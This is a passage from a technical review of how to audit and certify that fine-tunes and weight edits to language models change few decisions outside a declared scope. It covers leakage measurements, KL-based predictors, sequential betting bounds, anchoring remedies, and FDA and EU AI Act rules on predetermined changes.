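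Balachandran tried this on 785 pairs of models. At a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of the audits of harmless changes needed no marked answers. The rest, which had too much disagreement for that, needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random marking. In the main experiment, the method detected 98.6% of the changes that lowered accuracy by at least two points and raised no false alarms. However, 715 of the pairs were simple classifiers built on fixed features. The other 70 were language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned to sort text into categories, and the method detected about 92% of the harmful changes to these.

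Accuracy can fall by at most the share of answers that change, and the actual drop can be close to that limit. Compressing a classifier by halving the rank of its weights changed 15% of the answers at the median and lowered accuracy by 14 points.

This lets us interpret a low disagreement rate in terms of harm, which we can't do with KL. But the harm is still an average over traffic. Balachandran checks particular languages or subjects by testing each group separately and dividing the permitted error among the groups, which takes more traffic.

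### Changes inside and outside a declared scope

A useful edit should change some answers, so it would fail a test that allows few changes overall. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) therefore tests only the traffic outside the edit's intended scope. Before training, the developer writes down which inputs the edit should affect and publishes a hash of the description, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. After training, every changed decision outside the scope counts as leakage, even if the new answer is better.

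Let m be the share of traffic inside the scope and λ_in the share of those inputs on which the decision changed. Let λ be the leakage, which is the same share for inputs outside the scope. The share of all traffic that changed, φ, is the average of the two, weighted by how much traffic each covers:

$$\varphi = m\,\lambda_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,\lambda$$

In one experiment, Usama and Qadir trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to file science and technology news under business. News sorting made up 8.9% of the traffic, and the edit changed 23.7% of those decisions, which is 0.089 × 0.237, or 2.1%, of all decisions. A test that allows at most 2% of all decisions to change would reject this edit even if it changed nothing outside news sorting. A 5% limit would accept it in that case, but would also accept an edit that changed no news-sorting decisions and about 5.5% of all others.

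The developer has to set the scope before training, because afterwards anyone could define it to include every change and report zero leakage. The developer should also publish m, since a scope that covers all traffic also has zero leakage.

### A bound that allows repeated looking

The zero-failure rule assumes the tester chose the number of prompts in advance. Usama and Qadir simulated a tester who instead recalculates a standard 95% limit after every five prompts, up to 20,000, and stops as soon as the limit falls below 2%. When the true leakage was exactly 2%, the tester wrongly certified the edit 33% of the time.

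A bet shows how to fix this. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, prompt by prompt, that leakage is some value q below the tolerance ε. Each unchanged decision multiplies the gambler's money by (1 − q)/(1 − ε), and each changed decision multiplies it by q/ε. If leakage is exactly ε, the bets are fair, because the average multiplier is

$$\varepsilon\cdot\frac{q}{\varepsilon}+(1-\varepsilon)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}=q+(1-q)=1$$

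If leakage is above ε, the gambler loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, a gambler whose bets are fair or losing on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long they play. So the tester can check the gambler's money after every bet, stop when it reaches $20, and certify with 95% confidence that leakage is below ε.

With ε at 5% and q at 2%, each unchanged decision multiplies the money by 1.03 and each changed one multiplies it by 0.4. If the edit actually changes 2% of decisions, the money typically reaches $20 after about 250 prompts. With q = 0, it would reach $20 after only 59 unchanged decisions, but the first changed one would reduce it to zero. Usama and Qadir split the starting dollar among several values of q so that they don't have to guess one.

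They also use a version that spreads the money evenly over all values from 0 to 1. This gives a running upper limit that works for every tolerance at once. If no decision has changed after t prompts, the limit is

$$1-\left(\frac{0.05}{t+1}\right)^{1/t}$$

This is the zero-failure formula with the allowed 5% chance of error divided by t + 1. After 100 clean prompts, the limit is 7.3% instead of 2.95%, because it has to remain valid even if we look at any time and choose the tolerance later. The table shows the median number of prompts needed in simulations to certify leakage below 2%.

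| True leakage | Running limit | Tolerance fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 455 | 175 |
| 0.5% | 910 | 385 |
| 1.0% | 2,340 | 1,070 |
| 1.5% | 10,350 | 5,310 |

When the true leakage was 2%, the running limit wrongly certified the edit in 0.05% of simulations, and the fixed-tolerance test did so in 3.3%. These totals can include only prompts that are outside the scope and played no part in training or choosing the edit. Auditing several candidate edits requires the Bonferroni correction here too.

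### How far narrow edits leak

Usama and Qadir's "traffic" is a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven benchmarks and subject areas, so it isn't a sample of what users send. The model's decision is the option letter it gives the highest probability. The noise floor comes from batching, because a server processes several prompts together and the grouping affects rounding. Re-running the unchanged model with different batches altered 0.7% of decisions for Qwen2.5 7B and just under 1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

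They used LoRA to train separate versions on 2,000 medical questions, 2,000 legal questions and 2,000 news articles with the new filing rule.

| Edit | Traffic in scope | In-scope decisions changed | Leakage | Share of all changes that were in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 18.4% | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen, legal | 11.1% | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen, news | 8.9% | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% |
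| Llama, medical | 18.4% | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| Llama, legal | 11.1% | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama, news | 8.9% | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% |

Only about 7 to 36% of the decisions that such edits changed were inside the scope. For the Qwen news edit, the share was 9.7%, compared with 8.9% expected from changing decisions at random.

The medical edit changed 9.9% of the Qwen model's decisions outside the scope, but accuracy there rose by 1.1 points, so checking for a drop in accuracy would have missed the changes. About 4.4% of the decisions went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and 2.2% from one wrong answer to another.

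The news edit lowered accuracy outside its scope by 10.5 points on Qwen. The cause was an unintended pattern in the training questions. "Business" was always option C and "Science/Technology" was always option D, so the model partly learned to choose C. More than 80% of its out-of-scope changes were to C, and none were to D. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, leakage fell from 21.8% to 7.9%, still about eleven times the noise floor. A tester who expected side effects only on questions about business or science would have tested the wrong questions.

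Similarly, ten public fine-tunes of the same two models changed 6 to 14% of decisions, while accuracy moved by no more than 1.7 points. One fine-tune, trained in Russian, changed 14.1% of answers to questions in English. A Qwen version that no longer refuses requests changed 6.1% of multiple-choice answers, more than eight times the floor, and its accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

A question's subject barely helped predict which out-of-scope decisions would change. Usama and Qadir asked a language model whether each question fell within the edit's scope, and measured how similar the question was to the training data. These predictors scored between 0.42 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The margin between the original model's top two options scored 0.86 to 0.91 for the medical and legal edits. So, at least for this kind of edit, checking questions where the top two options were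 nearly tied is a better way to find side effects than checking questions on neighbouring subjects.

### KL outside the scope predicts leakage

Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants of their edits with several methods, on six models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Leakage had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the mean KL from the original model on out-of-scope inputs. This is good evidence for KL as a measure of side effects from deliberate edits, not just from compression. But they computed the KL over the option letters, on questions from the same pool and in the same format as the decisions it predicted.

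Mean KL was less precise for the edits closest to the original. Variants with a mean KL between 0.01 and 0.03 nats leaked anywhere from 1.4% to 5.2%. A count of individual prompts did better. A decision can change only if

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\ge\;\frac{g^2}{2}$$

where g is the original gap between the two highest option probabilities. A gap of 0.2 requires a KL of at least 0.02 nats, and a gap of 0.8 requires at least 0.32. The share of prompts that reach their own threshold is therefore an upper bound on the share of changed decisions. Among variants that leaked less than 6%, this bound had a rank correlation of 0.89 with leakage, compared with 0.74 for mean KL.

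Counting the prompts that reach their threshold also works as a preliminary check. In 99 variants, fewer than 10% of the prompts in a separate sample did so, and 93 of these variants leaked less than 5%. Someone who already computes KL on a reference set could report this count with almost no extra work, as long as the prompts come from the traffic being studied and ask for a short decision.

### Why most remedies failed

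Without some protection, none of the three edits qualified for a certificate of 5% leakage on either model. Usama and Qadir tried most of the usual remedies, and the results for the Qwen news edit show the drawback of each. The middle column gives the percentage-point increase in the share of science and technology articles that the model classified as business.

| Method | Intended change | Leakage |
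|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.7 | 21.8% |
| KL penalty on chat text | 83.9 | 19.8% |
| Penalty on the size of the weight change | 81.5 | 10.8% |
| Training on 1,000 of the original model's own decisions | 83.9 | 6.6% |
| Applying a quarter of the weight change | 35.8 | 4.4% |
| Strong KL penalty on the training prompts | 2.4 | 1.4% |
| KL penalty on multiple-choice questions from elsewhere | 83.5 | 1.8% |
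| KL penalty on out-of-scope questions from the pool | 84.3 | 1.6% |

The penalty on chat text used the original model's replies to 3,000 ordinary instructions, which is close to what many people use as a reference set. It barely reduced leakage, and on Llama it made almost no difference (30.0% compared with 30.5%). Keeping a model's chat replies close to the original evidently doesn't keep its multiple-choice decisions close, so a low KL on chat prompts would presumably have revealed little about those decisions.

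A strong penalty on the training prompts reduced leakage only by preventing the edit, since the model is supposed to change on those prompts. A smaller weight change weakened both the intended effect and the side effects.

Usama and Qadir call the last method in the table *anchoring*. During training, it penalises KL divergence from the original model on unlabelled prompts, at the position where the model picks its option letter. The format of these prompts mattered more than their subject. Questions from two datasets outside the pool worked nearly as well as questions from the pool, and including questions from inside the scope made no difference.

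With anchoring, the medical, legal and news edits all qualified for a 5% certificate on both models, after 200 to 1,750 out-of-scope prompts. Usama and Qadir had made many choices during the work, so they kept 11,951 questions aside for a final test. They retrained the six edits with new random seeds, and all six passed on these questions too.

Here the edit is again trained to keep KL low on reference prompts, so a low KL on the same prompts would be weak evidence. The certificates avoid this by using different questions, but these come from the same pool and have the same format, which is the most favourable case for anchoring. When the anchors covered only half of the subject areas, a strong penalty still gave a 5% certificate on the other half in seven of eight tests. The exception was the Llama medical edit, which leaked 5.5%.

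A change of format did more damage. Usama and Qadir trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. The training altered the substance of 36.3% of the model's short answers to unrelated factual questions. Anchoring on multiple-choice questions reduced this share only to 29.4%. Adding short written answers as anchors reduced it to 12.3%, against a noise floor of 5.9%.

Anchoring also has drawbacks. The medical edit improved Qwen's accuracy on medical questions by 2.8 points without anchoring and by 1.5 to 2.2 points with it. No anchored version of a third model, Mistral 7B, reliably qualified for a certificate. When training changed all the weights, anchoring worked well only with very small steps.

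### Knowledge edits

Usama and Qadir also inserted 400 false facts from CounterFact. Ordinary LoRA training on these facts changed 98.1% of the Qwen model's out-of-scope decisions and reduced its accuracy on them to 7.6%, well below the 28.6% expected from guessing. Every training example had rewarded an answer the model would previously have rejected, so it learned to avoid the answers it would otherwise have chosen. Mixing in 400 true facts reduced leakage to 12.1%, but the model then adopted fewer of the false facts.

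The specialised editing methods did much better on Qwen, where MEMIT leaked 2.4% and AlphaEdit 3.6%. Both qualified for a 5% certificate there, but on Llama they leaked 14.2% and 18.2%. Giving background text four times as much weight in MEMIT cut its leakage to 7.7%, and the model adopted slightly more of the new facts. The usual locality score also fell on Llama, from about 85% to 73% after MEMIT and 70% after AlphaEdit, so in this case it did reflect the problem. AlphaEdit did worse than MEMIT on both models, as it did in Liu and colleagues' KL measurements after 2,000 edits.

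A low overall rate can hide a high failure rate on one kind of question. When Usama and Qadir added anchoring to the training on false facts alone, the Qwen model's overall leakage was only 5.3%, but the model changed 89% of its answers to questions about neighbouring facts, which made up 3.6% of the traffic. This edit would have passed under a slightly looser tolerance. Usama and Qadir recommend a separate certificate for every group of inputs that matters, but someone has to identify those groups first.

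### What a certified rate leaves out

A 5% certificate allows up to 1 in 20 out-of-scope decisions to change, and it doesn't limit how bad each change is. A single new harmful answer could matter more than a hundred changed trivia answers. The medical edit changed 1.4% to 2.1% of the models' decisions to refuse or answer 720 unsafe prompts, compared with a noise floor of 0.3% to 1.0%. That is well within a 5% tolerance.

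The certificate also applies only to traffic like the sample. Balachandran tested the effect of traffic that changes during a test. The 95% interval missed the true running average at some point in 6.4% of trials with gradual change and 15.9% with sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 prompts lowered the miss rate to 0.01% of the restarted periods with gradual change and 6.5% with bursts. Restarting helps because old prompts no longer count, but it also discards evidence.

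Leakage adds up when a developer makes several edits in a row. If a decision outside every declared scope differs from the first model's, at least one of the edits changed it, so the total drift is at most the sum of the individual leaks. After four edits with anchoring, the drift was 4.3% on Qwen and 5.8% on Llama, compared with 19.0% and 41.1% without it. But the guarantee weakens with each edit, because the bounds add up. Twenty edits certified at 5% each give a bound of 100%, which doesn't rule out any amount of drift.

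The most serious limit concerns free text. The certificates carried over fairly well to multiple-choice questions that the models answered in their own words, where anchored edits changed 1.6 to 3.4% of the answers. For open-ended chat, Usama and Qadir used 2,000 prompts and had a larger Qwen model judge whether two replies had the same substance, ignoring wording and minor details.

| Change to the model | Qwen replies with different substance | Llama replies with different substance |
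|---|---|---|
| None, different batches | 21.4% | 11.4% |
| Tiny random weight change | 23.2% | 27.6% |
| Medical edit | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| Medical edit, strong anchoring | 24.3% | 31.9% |

Batching the prompts differently altered the substance of 11 to 21% of the unchanged model's replies, even under greedy decoding, because rounding can decide a near-tie between tokens early in a reply. So neither the unchanged model nor any edited version could qualify for a certificate that at most 5%, or even 10%, of replies change in substance.

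Software whose output doesn't depend on the batch would remove the first source of noise, but probably wouldn't solve the whole problem. The model with the tiny random weight change ran in the same batches as the original, and about a quarter of its replies still changed. Usama and Qadir suggest certifying how far an edit's effects exceed this kind of noise floor, which nobody has done yet. They also didn't check the judge against human ratings, so some of the apparent changes may be the judge's mistakes.

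### Rules on changes declared in advance

Regulators already let some companies declare changes to an AI system before making them. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new permission for a significant change. *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in December 2022, removes this requirement for changes consistent with an approved "predetermined change control plan", provided the device is also safe and effective without the change. The government may set performance requirements for these changes and require the maker to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended.

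The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) non-binding *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI-enabled device describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The December 2024 version recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a particular performance test. A change is consistent with the plan only if the plan describes it and the maker follows the stated methods. A maker that departs from those methods will probably need new permission.

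The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn while in use, and it isn't limited to medical devices. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system triggers a new official assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* says that changes from continued learning don't count as one if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed at the start. *Article 43.4*, in myctrl.tools' copy of the Act, adds that the technical documentation must describe them. The recital refers to systems that adapt automatically, so a weight edit that an engineer makes by hand may not qualify. The Act's duties for high-risk systems also won't apply for some time, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

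Neither the American statute nor Article 43.4 sets a numerical limit on undeclared changes. A leakage certificate could be part of the evidence that an edit stayed within its plan. It couldn't show that a device remained safe and effective, because it counts changed decisions but doesn't measure whether they are correct. For software that reads X-rays, a 5% certificate would allow 1 in 20 readings outside the declared scope to change, and a regulator would presumably want to know which ones.
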